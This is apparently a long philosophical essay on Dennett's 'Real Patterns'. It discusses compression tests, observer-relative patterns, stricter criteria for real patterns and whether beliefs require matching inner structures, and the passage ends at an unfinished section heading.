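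Repeating this calculation for Anna at her closed bus stop would require a list of everything she might do, and there is no agreed way to make one. The neighbor's correct predictions are good evidence that her behavior contains some regularity. But Dennett offered no bit map of human behavior against which to measure compression, so the case for beliefs depends on predictive success, unlike the case for the bars.

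## How patterns depend on the observer's tolerance for error, resources and interests

Two people can use different patterns in the same data and both predict successfully. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett gave several reasons for this, including what observers can notice, how much error they tolerate, and what they want the pattern for.

### Noticing, tolerating and needing

People who see the bars in frame B at a glance would probably miss them in hexadecimal, and a figure with left-right symmetry often stops looking symmetrical when tilted by a few degrees. Knowledge also affects which patterns people see. Expert chess players can recall a whole position from a real game after a quick look, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Beginners find both boards equally hard. Dennett compared the experts to English speakers, who can remember a sentence about a frightened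 cat far more easily than the same letters jumbled.

Only limited observers have this problem. Anyone can convert a frame into hexadecimal and back without losing a dot. As *Conditional probing* (2021) points out, two representations that can be converted into each other without loss are equally useful to an observer who can apply any function to them.

Tolerance for noise affects what counts as the same pattern. Someone who wants an exact copy of frame A needs the bar-code rule and the positions of all 225 exceptions. Someone who cares how noisy the frame is, but not where the noise falls, needs only "bar code with 25% noise", a description that fits frame C equally well. Someone who ignores the noise needs only "bar code". Nobody could rebuild frame A from either of the two shorter descriptions. Descriptions of people, such as "he will duck", are usually incomplete in the same way.

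Dennett illustrated the role of interests with an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt. An insect-eating bird tracks its prey one insect at a time, but an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Dennett suggested that "ant" is a mass term for anteaters, as "rice" is for people, who rarely care about a single grain. Both animals exploit real facts about where insects are, and an anteater that followed each ant would gain little for the effort. Dennett thought that biological and cultural evolution had made most choices about how much detail to track for us. Scientists and engineers make some of these choices deliberately, for example when they use Newton's mechanics because Einstein's is harder to calculate with and rarely changes the answer enough to matter.

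### Jones and Brown place their bets

Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones expects bar code with as much noise as in frame E, so he is wrong 33 percent of the time. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the simpler pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on it, perhaps richer than Brown, because Brown has to work so hard on each prediction that he places fewer bets.

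Dennett didn't calculate their winnings, but a simple model shows when Jones would be right. Suppose that every bet pays even money and that each man always stakes a fraction f of his current wealth. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If he is wrong with probability p, the average number of times his wealth doubles per bet is

(1 − p) log2(1 + f) + p log2(1 − f)

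This is largest when f equals 1 − 2p, and it then simplifies to 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

H(p), the entropy of the error rate, measures in bits how uncertain the bettor still is about each dot. Jones should stake 34 percent of his wealth on each bet. He gains about 0.085 doublings per bet, so his wealth doubles roughly every 12 bets. Brown should stake 90 percent and gains about 0.71 doublings per bet. Jones's wealth still grows faster than Brown's if he can place more than about 8.4 bets for each of Brown's, for example if he needs one second per dot and Brown needs ten.

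The bar-code rule also saves 0.085 bits per dot in a large frame with 33 percent noise. At even money, then, a bettor's gains and the shortening of the description measure the same thing.

But profits also depend on who takes the other side of the bet. A bookmaker who knew about the bars would set the odds accordingly, and Jones would then make nothing on average, even though the bars would be as real as before. Brown would still gain about 0.63 doublings per bet. Jones's wealth is therefore good evidence that he has found a pattern, but an end to his profits would not by itself show that the pattern had gone.

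Each man can accept that the other's pattern exists. Brown's rule includes the bars and adds to them. Jones can accept that what he treats as noise has a pattern and still decide that using it takes too long. The best choice for each depends on how quickly he can calculate and how bad an error would be for him.

### Two interpretations of Ella

This easy compromise is unavailable in Dennett's next example, in which Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to her. Their interpretations mostly agree, but Brown's predicts that she will decide to kill herself, while Jones's predicts that she will not. Dennett supposes that the two interpretations are equally reliable over the long run. When they disagree, each is right some of the time, and neither man can learn from these successes how to improve his interpretation.

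If Ella kills herself, Brown's prediction was correct. Dennett denied that this would necessarily make Brown's interpretation the better one. Jones can count the case among the errors he expected to make, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Evidence from her last moments would favor Brown, but Dennett thought that anyone who went into such detail would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. He still thought that some interpretations could be refuted, such as one that requires the claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

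Dennett concluded that no deeper fact would decide which beliefs were really Ella's. He thought Davidson's comparison with temperature scales fails here. A formula converts any Fahrenheit reading into Celsius, so accurate readings on either scale support the same prediction about whether a pond will freeze. Brown's interpretation can't be converted into Jones's this way, because Brown and Jones make different predictions about what Ella will do.

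A critic can answer that such a tie is unlikely to last, because a person who intends to kill herself may also give away her possessions or stop making plans, and each would count in Brown's favor. Dennett granted that further evidence might settle many cases but held that it need not settle all of them. He gave no real example of a lasting tie, so he showed at most that one is possible.

Other critics want something besides behavior to decide the matter. Fodor looked for it in the structure of the brain. Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, argues that the reality of intentional states should rest on a basic kind of intentionality that exists whether or not anyone ascribes it. Such a basis could show that Ella's states are about something independently of any interpreter. To settle the dispute between Jones and Brown, it would also have to be specific enough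 to distinguish intending to die from not intending to.

Critics can also make a case from the predictions alone. Suppose each man makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about Ella and gets 900 right. They disagree 100 times, and each is right in 50 of those cases. That leaves 850 cases where both are right and 50 where both are wrong. A third person who hears both predictions can be about 94 percent confident when they agree, and should give even odds when they don't. Recording what Ella did would take about 469 bits given one man's predictions, but about 379 given both men's. Each man could set better odds by listening to the other, even if he never learned which of them would be right when they disagreed.

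This weakens the idea that the two interpretations capture everything that can be found from the intentional stance. But we still can't tell what Ella intended, because the combined forecast is inconclusive in exactly the cases where the two men disagree. A realist will say that the third person is uncertain about a fact, while Dennett could say there is no fact to be uncertain about. The odds would be the same either way.

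### Measuring information for a limited observer

Jones and Brown differ in how much calculation they are willing to do, which standard measures of information ignore. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted coded messages. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the encrypted messages carry as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them.

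Xu and colleagues represent an observer by a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule takes some evidence X, or no evidence, and gives probabilities for an outcome Y. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average number of bits that any rule in V needs to encode the outcome when the evidence is available, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average without it. The usable information that X provides about Y is the difference:

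I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's measure. If V contains only the rules Jones can manage, a dot's position gives him about 0.085 bits of usable information about its color. For Brown, the figure is about 0.71 bits. Decrypting a message increases the usable information in it. Such an increase is impossible on Shannon's measure, because processing data cannot add information about anything else.

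In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used short videos of moving digits whose motion followed fixed rules. On Shannon's measure, every pair of frames shares the same amount of information, so the measure can't be used to tell which frames are close together. When the researchers restricted the observer to one type of neural network, they could recover the order of frames fewer than nine apart. The order was already in the videos, but the measure reflected it only when the observer was limited.

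Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put a time limit on the two-part code, which describes a pattern and then the noise. They consider only programs that finish within a limit T. Each program P assigns probabilities to the possible data X, and the best program is the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that the observer has to treat as random.

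The definition gives a clear answer about frame F, whose noise came from a short program. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographically secure random-number generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy for any observer whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the data. (Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it.) If the noise in a very large version of frame F came from such a generator, the frame would have a short description, but these observers would find only noise.

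More computing power can also reduce the structure that an observer needs. Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks on a simpler relative of the Game of Life, a single row of cells in which glider-like patterns form and collide. The networks had to predict the row many steps later. Some predicted it directly, and others first worked out the rows in between. When computing power was scarce, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity at first rose with computing power. Above a threshold, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter one, and both the total length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

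Finzi and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the direct networks had been learning more and more kinds of glider and collision, while the step-by-step networks had learned the short underlying rule and applied it repeatedly. They expect such drops to be rare, because more computing power reveals more structure in most natural data.

Nozick's Martians have time to calculate everything, so they are in a similar position to the step-by-step networks. But the gliders were still in the row when the networks no longer had to use them. Epiplexity is the length of the best program for a given time limit, so a fall in it shows that this program has become shorter, not that a pattern has ceased to exist.

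### What is relative to the observer

Dennett made two claims about patterns that are hard to reconcile. He wrote that a pattern is "by definition" a candidate for recognition, which ties it to observers. He also held that a pattern exists if the data have a shorter description, even if nobody can come up with it.

The claims are compatible if a candidate for recognition is anything that some possible observer could recognize. Dennett probably meant this, since he spoke of discernibility in principle and said that other creatures might perceive patterns that are invisible to us. The bars in the hexadecimal frame then cause no difficulty. But an observer who knew the random-number generator could also find the bars in frame F, a pattern that Dennett dismissed as degenerate. He therefore has to either accept that F contains a pattern or exclude some possible observers and explain which limits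 on observers count and why.

A better approach would keep the compression test as the account of what exists and treat recognition as a separate matter that depends on the observer's resources. Frame F would then contain a pattern that people looking at the dots cannot discern. This sounds no odder than saying that a coded message has a meaning nobody has worked out.

The same distinction helps with the larger question of whether reality itself is relative to observers. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* comes close to saying that it is, at least for agents, but accepts that how well the intentional stance models a system for a given observer is an objective fact. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, instead reads Dennett as saying that whether a program describes the data accurately does not depend on the observer. On this reading,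 the observer's goals and limits only help decide which of several good compressions to use, by settling how much detail to lose and how much calculation to accept.

Gładziejewski's reading fits most of Dennett's examples better. Individual ants exist however an anteater finds its food, and Jones's bars remain in the data when Brown bets on a more complicated pattern. The newer measures don't support a stronger relativism either. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) correctly calls usable information "observer-relative", but once the observer's prediction rules are specified, the amount is a mathematical fact. Similarly, bats can hear a 30-kilohertz tone and people cannot, regardless of anyone's opinion.

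A third position gives observers a larger role. Rouse (2020), in *Stance and Being*, builds on the philosopher Kukla, who treats Dennett's stances as embodied strategies for coping with things. If that is right, taking the intentional stance toward Anna at her bus stop might include greeting her and making room for her on the bench, as well as predicting where she will stand. The patterns an observer can deal with would then depend on the observer's body and skills, not just on a choice between descriptions. But coping can fail, as when someone greets a mannequin and waits for an answer, so the observer does not decide what is real on this account either.

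Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, sees a danger in relying on usefulness. If all patterns exist and the "real" ones are just those worth using, then a scientist who calls fluids real does nothing differently from one who uses the theory of fluids but avoids the word. The view then moves back toward instrumentalism, this time about solid matter as well as beliefs. Wallace answers that the approximate agreement between large collections of atoms and the equations for fluids, under suitable conditions, is a mathematical result, while the choice of how to put those equations into words is a matter of convenience. He is cautious about applying this answer outside physics. Beliefs are an example of the difficulty, since nobody has derived the regularities of folk psychology from the behavior of neurons in the same way.

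Ella remains the hardest case for the view that observers only choose among real patterns. Dennett said that the patterns Jones and Brown find could be "equally real". But if everything in a real pattern were true, Ella would both intend and not intend to kill herself. To avoid this contradiction, Dennett has to say that her behavior really fits each interpretation to some degree of accuracy, but that not every attribution in either one is true. If both men say that she likes to talk about football on Mondays, their disagreement about other things is no reason to doubt it. But whether she intended to kill herself would depend on whose interpretation one used, so despite his realism about patterns, Dennett is still a relativist about some of the mental states that people most want to know about.

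## Stricter tests for which patterns are real

Dennett's compression test is easy to pass. Suppose someone describes frame B, which has 10 percent noise, but puts every bar one dot too far to the right. The misplaced bars differ from the clean pattern at nine dots in each row of 90. With the noise included, about 162 of the frame's 900 dots are exceptions. The catalogue method still leaves some 280 bits for stating the rule, compared with 472 when the bars are in the right place. By Dennett's criterion the misplaced bars are therefore a real pattern, even though they are useless to anyone who knows where the bars start.

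The compression test also counts as real some patterns that are accidents of the data at hand, and some that an investigator has read into the data through an elaborate interpretation. Philosophers have proposed stricter tests to exclude these, though one has concluded that no test can. Several of them wrote chapters for *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), edited by Tyler Millhouse, Stephen Petersen and Don Ross. Millhouse told the University of Arizona that Dennett had planned to write a short response to each chapter, but Dennett died before he could.

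### Projectible and not redundant

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed the best-known stricter test in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). According to McAllister, they wanted to avoid two results that Dennett seemed to allow: a proliferation of real patterns, and a reality that varies with how much noise an observer tolerates.

They required a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports calculations about unobserved cases. The equations of gravity are projectible because they give the future positions of moving bodies from any number of starting points, but a table that pairs one input with one output is not. The pattern must also carry information about some data more economically than a bit map does, and those data must not be fully calculable from a simpler real pattern.

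Ladyman and Ross measured economy by logical depth, the number of steps that the shortest program takes to produce its output. This measure suits the Game of Life, where describing the grid in terms of gliders saves calculation but doesn't shorten the program. Suñé and Martínez restated the definition using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, and pointed out that the choice of measure makes no difference to the example they used against the definition.

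The ban on simpler rivals is meant to enforce non-redundancy, the principle that we should accept all the patterns needed to reconstruct the data in full, and no others. Suñé and Martínez built a dataset for which the ban fails. They joined three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, each 200 megabytes long, into a single string, A. The dataset, D, is A written twice. It is 1,200 megabytes long, but its complexity is only about 600 megabytes, because a program that contains A can print it twice. They then made a string Q by adding 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to A1.

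They compared these strings using conditional Kolmogorov complexity. K(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when given T as input. The more information T contains about S, the shorter this program is.

| Available string | Its length (MB) | Shortest program for D, given that string (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | almost 0 |
| A1 | 200 | about 400 |
| Q | 400 | about 400 |

With A available, a program of 54 bytes is enough. Q helps exactly as much as A1 does, although half of Q is padding. Q still passes Ladyman and Ross's test, as restated, because it would fail only if a simpler string yielded the whole of D, and no string much shorter than 600 megabytes can. Anyone can make more such patterns by padding a real one, as long as the result stays below 600 megabytes. The misplaced bars in frame B also pass, because no description as short as theirs reproduces every noisy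 dot.

Always preferring the shorter of two patterns would eliminate Q, but it would also eliminate A1 in favor of the first half of A2, which is shorter and describes a different part of the data. The test has to establish whether one pattern repeats what another already provides. Suñé and Martínez therefore call a pattern Q dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

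The equation means that anyone who has P gains nothing by also having Q. The inequality prevents two equivalent patterns from eliminating each other. By their definition, a pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and is not dispensable for it. A1 now eliminates the padded string, because A1 is half as complex and 400 megabytes remain to be specified with or without the padding. The first half of A2 does not eliminate A1, because also having A1 would shorten the remaining program by 200 megabytes.

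This repair works well for 200 megabytes of padding but poorly for near-duplicates. An instruction a few bits long can turn the misplaced bars into the correct ones, or the reverse. Which version eliminates the other then depends on tiny differences in program length, which vary with the programming language.

The definition also counts every stretch of A as real, since nothing simpler contains the same digits. Suñé and Martínez want A1 to count because researchers who had found only A1 would have learned something valuable about D. That is reasonable, but someone who already has A doesn't need A1 to reconstruct anything, so the new definition doesn't strictly enforce the non-redundancy principle either.

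Suñé and Martínez acknowledge that, under their definition, any random string becomes a real pattern if someone writes it out twice and calls the result a dataset. They reply that the data must come from actual research, but leave it to others to say exactly what qualifies. Their definition also does not separately require a pattern to hold for new cases, so it offers less protection against regularities that hold only in the recorded data.

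### How much reading-in a pattern needs

These definitions apply to strings of data, but a scientist usually starts with a physical system. The scientist then has to decide which of the system's states correspond to which parts of a model, a step that hardly matters for printed dots.

A brain scan involves much more interpretation. The Santa Fe Institute describes a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. They did it to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data. Chance can produce such a signal. Suppose the software divides the brain into 100,000 small volumes and flags any whose activity matches the task so closely that the match would occur by chance only once in 1,000 cases. About 100 volumes will be flagged by chance. A one-in-1,000 match provides about 10 bits of information,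 but picking out one volume from 100,000 takes about 17, so the investigator has put in more information than the match provides.

In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Millhouse proposed that a pattern is less real the more complex a program must be to interpret the system faithfully as having it. If a short program can do this, the system has the pattern to a high degree.

His proposal also bears on a claim by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. Suppose someone wants a rock to run a program that passes through states 1, 2, 1 and 3. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so they can record its condition at four successive moments and label the records 1, 2, 1 and 3. Under that labeling, the rock has run the program. Chalmers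 (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation.

Millhouse offered such an account in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*. An interpretation has to map the system's physical states to the machine's states, and the machine's inputs to things that someone could do to the system. It also has to match what the machine would have done with other inputs to what the system would have done. Between rival interpretations, the one with the lower Kolmogorov complexity is better. In a working computer, the mapping can be short because physical states with the same meaning resemble one another; every 1 might be a high voltage, for example. The rock's states don't resemble one another in this way, so the interpreter has to list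 them. For a program with 1,024 states that runs for a million steps, the labels alone would take ten million bits, and they would not indicate what the rock would have done with a different input.

But an interpreter can shorten the list. A hot rock's temperature shows how long it has been cooling, so the interpreter can run the program on a laptop for the corresponding number of steps and assign the resulting state to the rock. If the program takes inputs, the interpreter can scratch them on the rock and read them back. This interpretation is only slightly longer than the program, so for a short program the rock does almost as well as a computer. To exclude the rock, we also have to count the calculation that the interpretation requires, since someone who wanted chess moves from the rock would have to work out every move without its help. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's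 popcorn* takes this approach, arguing that such examples fail on grounds of computational complexity.

The choice of volumes must be what makes the salmon's signal spurious. The length of the processing can't be, because similar software processes the scans of living people. If the same region responds in one living subject after another, the investigator has to specify it only once, and the information needed to do so becomes small compared with the data it helps to predict.

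The same consideration matters for beliefs. A program that could infer from Anna's walk to the bakery that she expected a bus there would have to recognize streets, poles and people, so it would be long. Beliefs come out much less real than voltages in a computer if we count the program's full length for every person, but the length per person is negligible if we count it once for everyone the interpretation fits. Counting it once seems fairer, because people use the same concepts for everyone they meet.

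### Atoms and fluid in the same box

Physicists know much more about how their descriptions at different levels are related. Wallace asks what is inside a sealed box, a few centimeters across, that contains water or chlorine gas. One theory describes the contents as about 10^24 atoms. A complete description then takes 6 × 10^24 numbers, three for each atom's position and three for its velocity. Another theory describes the contents as a continuous fluid, using a few smooth functions for quantities such as density and temperature. Neither theory uses the other's concept of what is in the box.

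Physicists have derived the equations for fluids from the equations for atoms, and in many cases have calculated a fluid's properties this way and matched the measurements. This counts against the view that each theory is true in its own domain and that nothing connects them. Wallace objects to the view that a fluid is just all its atoms taken together, because the atoms are isolated points in empty space, whereas the fluid is continuous. He adds that composition works even worse elsewhere in physics. Quarks, for instance, are excitations of a field, so a proton is not made of three quarks in the way that a wall is made of bricks. Calling the fluid a convenient fiction would make atoms fictions too, because they depend on quantum fields, and space and time would probably be fictions as well.

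Wallace thinks the fluid is a pattern in the atoms' behavior, and that it is real because theories that include it predict and explain so well. He calls this rule "Dennett's Criterion" and once used it to argue that the many worlds in one interpretation of quantum mechanics exist. But he considers it only part of the answer, because it leaves unclear what we add by calling a useful pattern real.

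He finds the rest of the answer in structural realism, the view that science fundamentally describes the structure of the world rather than listing its objects. In his version, a physical theory represents the world through its mathematics, and stating the theory in words adds commitments that the mathematics lacks. For example, one could treat a fluid's density as basic and get a region's mass by adding up the density inside it, or treat mass as basic and define density as mass divided by volume in ever smaller regions. In words these are rival claims about what is fundamental, but the equations are the same, and physicists do not ask which claim is true.

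On this view, "the box contains a fluid" is true because the best wording of the theory that works at that scale refers to a fluid. "The box contains atoms" is true for the same reason at a smaller scale. The derivation connects the two theories, and there is no further question about how the fluid itself is related to the atoms. Critics may feel that they asked what exists and were told how best to describe it. Wallace partly agrees, since he calls the pursuit of ontology a second-order activity.

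Wallace tentatively extends the view to beliefs. The intentional stance gives a fairly reliable account of what people do, and its best wording refers to beliefs, so beliefs exist at the scale where it works. If existing in this way made beliefs second-rate, atoms would be second-rate too. The comparison removes one reason for doubting beliefs, that they belong to a higher level. But the mathematics is missing in this case. Wallace notes that the other sciences rely on ordinary language much more heavily than physics does, and folk psychology is expressed almost entirely in ordinary language.

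### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister thinks that no test can separate real patterns from bogus ones. In the survey of sea levels, oceanographers find many patterns smaller than the equatorial bulge and the regional differences, such as the Pacific standing about 0.2 meters higher than the Atlantic at the Panama Canal. They attribute these patterns to winds, tides, currents and differences in the water's density. But anyone can also subtract from the data a map that no oceanographer could explain, and treat what is left as the remainder.

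According to McAllister, a test that sorts these maps cannot assume that we already know which structures the world contains, and it cannot depend on our preferences. He argues that Ladyman and Ross violate both conditions. Their definition refers to what a "physically possible device" could calculate, and so relies on current physics. He also reads their ban on simpler rivals as allowing only one real pattern per dataset, a limit they do not justify. But on Suñé and Martínez's reading, a rival eliminates a pattern only if it yields the data in full, so A, A1 and Q all pass together. If they are right, the definition lets in too many patterns rather than too few.

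His objections to compression and projectibility were that interference from other causes can hide a real pattern, and that a failed prediction shows only that the new data are noisier. He also imagines a dataset containing every observation in science. No data would remain to predict, and he argues that the order in which people noticed the patterns cannot affect which of them are real. He is right about the order, but testing predictions doesn't require later data. A researcher could look for patterns in a random half of the observations and check them against the other half, where a pattern fitted to accidents in the first half would usually fail.

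After rejecting the tests, McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. He argues that the world causes the whole of every dataset, so it must also cause every component, and any pattern is a component. He had gone further in *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010), arguing that distinct patterns are evidence of distinct structures and that the world therefore has all possible structures.

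The argument fails at the inference from the whole to its components. A bathtub may contain 50 liters of water, and 50 equals 80 minus 30, but it does not follow that a tap supplied 80 liters and a drain removed 30. The causes determine the total, but not every way of dividing that total corresponds to something that happened.

The same is true of the sea. A map could show the water forming a smiling face ten meters high across the Pacific. The real data equal this map plus a remainder, but so would data from a perfectly flat sea or a sea on another planet. We can subtract the map from every possible dataset, so it is no evidence about any particular one. McAllister cites Einstein's argument that physicists should not distinguish two kinds of electromagnetic induction if their measurements show no difference. By that standard, the smiling face should also have to make some difference to the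 measurements. How well the face fits does vary from one sea to another, but McAllister has ruled that the size of the remainder cannot matter.

We can measure this fit by how much the pattern compresses the data. If sea heights vary by 20 kilometers, recording them to the nearest meter takes about 14 bits per location. If the receiver already knows the shape of the bulge, only the remaining differences need recording, and since these span about 150 meters, they take about seven bits per location. Describing the bulge takes only a few numbers, so subtracting it saves about seven million bits over a million locations, while subtracting the smiling face would save nothing.

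McAllister's best evidence is that scientists often find signal in what others treated as noise. Astronomers studying the spectra of stars used to disregard dark lines caused by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used the old spectra to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century. This is a good reason to keep a remainder. But those lines had a regular form that she could recognize across spectra, so they would also pass Dennett's test. The example shows that data can contain more real patterns than anyone has looked for, which is much weaker than the claim that every pattern is real.

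Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, responds differently to critics who invent what she calls "philosophically perverse patterns". She argues that the bare definition of a pattern was never supposed to rule particular examples in or out. The smiling face is then not an objection to the definition, but calling beliefs real patterns is also less informative, because the lectern's desire to stay where it is might be one too. Anyone defending beliefs in particular still has to say what they have that the lectern's desire lacks.

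Ladyman offers a good candidate for a stricter test in *Patterns All The Way Up*, his chapter for the 2026 volume. He argues that scientists accept an object as real when independent kinds of measurement agree about it. They did not all accept atoms until very different experiments in chemistry and physics gave matching values for Avogadro's number, which is used to calculate how many atoms a sample contains. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, and accepted them after magnetic data from the ocean floor also supported the idea. Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model of science in this respect, because gliders appear in only one kind of data.

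This test distinguishes the equatorial bulge from the smiling face. The rotation that explains the bulge also explains the nightly movement of the stars, while nothing else in nature shows any trace of the face. McAllister mentions agreement between datasets as a possible criterion, but his criticism of it is in his earlier papers. He could object that recognizing that two experiments measure the same thing requires some theory, which would violate his first condition. But the theory does not guarantee that the measurements will agree. The values for Avogadro's number could have disagreed, and then the case for atoms would have been much weaker.

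Beliefs can pass a modest version of this test. Before the stop moved, Anna might have told a colleague that her bus left from the bakery, set her alarm to catch it there, and directed a stranger to the same spot. Her belief unifies these acts as Bennett required, whereas the lectern's desire explains only why it stays put. However, Anna's acts are all behavior, and the evidence for atoms was more varied.

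## Whether beliefs must match structures inside the system

Anna's brain is the obvious place to look for another kind of evidence about her beliefs. Some philosophers hold that a belief is real only if it matches a separate structure inside the believer, while others hold that a pattern in what the believer does is enough.

### Five accounts of what makes a belief real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compared five positions on the reality of beliefs. He asked whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centers of gravity, and left aside whether anything is ultimately real.

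Fodor required the closest match between beliefs and structures in the brain. He held that people think in a language of thought, or Mentalese, whose sentences the brain stores and rearranges much as a computer handles strings of symbols. On this view, Anna believes that her bus leaves from the bakery only if her brain contains a sentence with that meaning that helps to cause her behavior. Dennett imagined a "syntactoscope" that could detect such sentences by their form alone. If neuroscientists thoroughly understood the brain and found nothing like these sentences, Anna would have no beliefs by Fodor's standard, even if her neighbors could predict her behavior well.

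Davidson and Dennett both compared attributing a belief to taking a measurement. A temperature reading sums up the motion of many molecules without matching any one of them, and "she thinks the bus stops there" may sum up the state of a whole brain and body in a similar way. On this view, beliefs are real as long as attributing them predicts what people do. Evidence that these attributions predict no better than guesswork would count against both philosophers' views. A lasting tie like the one imagined over Ella would count only against Davidson's, because his comparison with temperature scales doesn't allow for one.

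Engel (1995) objects in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* that the idea of a pattern is too vague to support even mild realism. Physicists know which forces a center of gravity summarizes, but Dennett does not say which physical structures a belief summarizes. Engel is right that the explanation is unfinished, but this isn't evidence that the measurements fail.

Dennett attributed to Richard Rorty the view that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. On this view, only people's habit of talking about beliefs would make a belief real, and folk psychology would seem to work because its users encourage one another to think so. Success that doesn't depend on such encouragement counts against this view. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are. Dennett also remarked that people have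 got rich by selling the patterns of astrology but not by betting on them, whereas a neighbor who bet on Anna's route to work would usually win. But Dennett was partly guessing at what Rorty would say, so his argument may not apply to Rorty's considered view.

Paul Churchland's eliminative materialism denies that beliefs exist. Churchland admired the predictive power of folk psychology, but he expected neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better that people would abandon talk of beliefs, except perhaps in daily life. By this standard, beliefs would be real only if a mature neuroscience still had a use for them. Dennett granted that a full description of the neurons would predict more, but he compared using one to sending an image dot by dot, and thought it might take so much work that nobody would switch. He offered to take bets against a replacement, and 35 years later none has appeared.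 This counts against Churchland's hope that a replacement might come soon, but not against eliminative materialism itself.

### Sharp bars from a blurred process

Fodor could explain the success of folk psychology by comparing it to Dennett's frames A to F, in which noise partly hides perfect bars. In the same way, a clean process in the brain might manipulate sentences while distraction and slips obscure the result.

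Dennett printed a second set of frames to show that much the same picture can arise in the opposite way. In the top frame, the black dots thin out gradually on either side of five centers, so the bars have no edges. He then repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at random on the frame, each time giving the dots inside it the color of the majority. Suppose 70 percent of the dots in a column are black. Three of them picked at random have a black majority about 78 percent of the time. If the dots were also independent in every later round, the third round would bring the share of black dots to 96 percent, while a column that started at 30 percent would fall to 4 percent. Dark gray areas turn nearly black and light gray areas nearly white, which gives the bars edges.

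Dennett and Churchland suggested that language sharpens reports of belief in a similar way, because words are separate units. Someone with mixed feelings about her job may answer "yes" when a friend asks whether she wants to leave. Her answer may be more definite than her state of mind. Churchland compared such a statement to a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional solid.

Crisp reports are therefore poor evidence for crisp sentences in the brain, though they are not evidence against them either. More data could help to decide. Dennett pointed out that the blurred process more often puts an edge one dot out of place, at column 9 or 11 instead of 10. The equivalent in people might be answers that change with the order of the questions, though Fodor could attribute those changes to noise.

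A system can reason in an orderly way without rules written inside it, just as it can give crisp reports without sentences written inside it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would be absurd as a description of actual mental processes, but she valued it for describing an order that is present whenever people act intentionally. Dennett compared this order to the aerodynamics of a bird's wing. Natural selection shaped wings to conform to aerodynamic principles without putting a statement of those principles in the bird.

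### Fodor's argument from systematic thought

Fodor's best argument for inner sentences starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and it does not depend on how people report their beliefs. He set out the argument in *Psychosemantics* (1987), and he and Zenon Pylyshyn developed it a year later. A tourist who has memorized a phrase book may be able to ask for the bill but not to complain that it is wrong, because the tourist learned each phrase as a separate item. Fluent speakers have no such gaps, since they build their sentences from words. If thoughts also consist of parts, one for John, one for Mary and one for loving, then someone who can assemble either thought has everything needed to assemble the other. Without such parts, it is hard to see why the two abilities should always come together.

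Describing beliefs as measurements does not explain this. One reply is that a network of simple units could behave systematically without containing any sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted this, but answered that it would be just as easy to build a network that could think only the first thought, so the theory would not explain the regularity in people. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a neural network matched people at combining newly learned made-up words, after training on many small tasks that called for such combinations. Systematic behavior therefore does not require a designer to put in symbols. But the network may have learned something that works like symbols, and it needed training aimed at that ability.

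Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that every belief has its own sentence in the system. Dennett cites a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helps an opponent predict the program, but no line of code contains such a rule. The tendency comes from many other rules working together. Fodor replied that a thinker's rules need not be written down anywhere, as long as the brain or program explicitly represents what they operate on, such as the positions the chess program considers. This concession means that the programmer's remark can be true without a matching sentence inside the program, and much of what people say about one another is similar.

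### A machine that only looks things up

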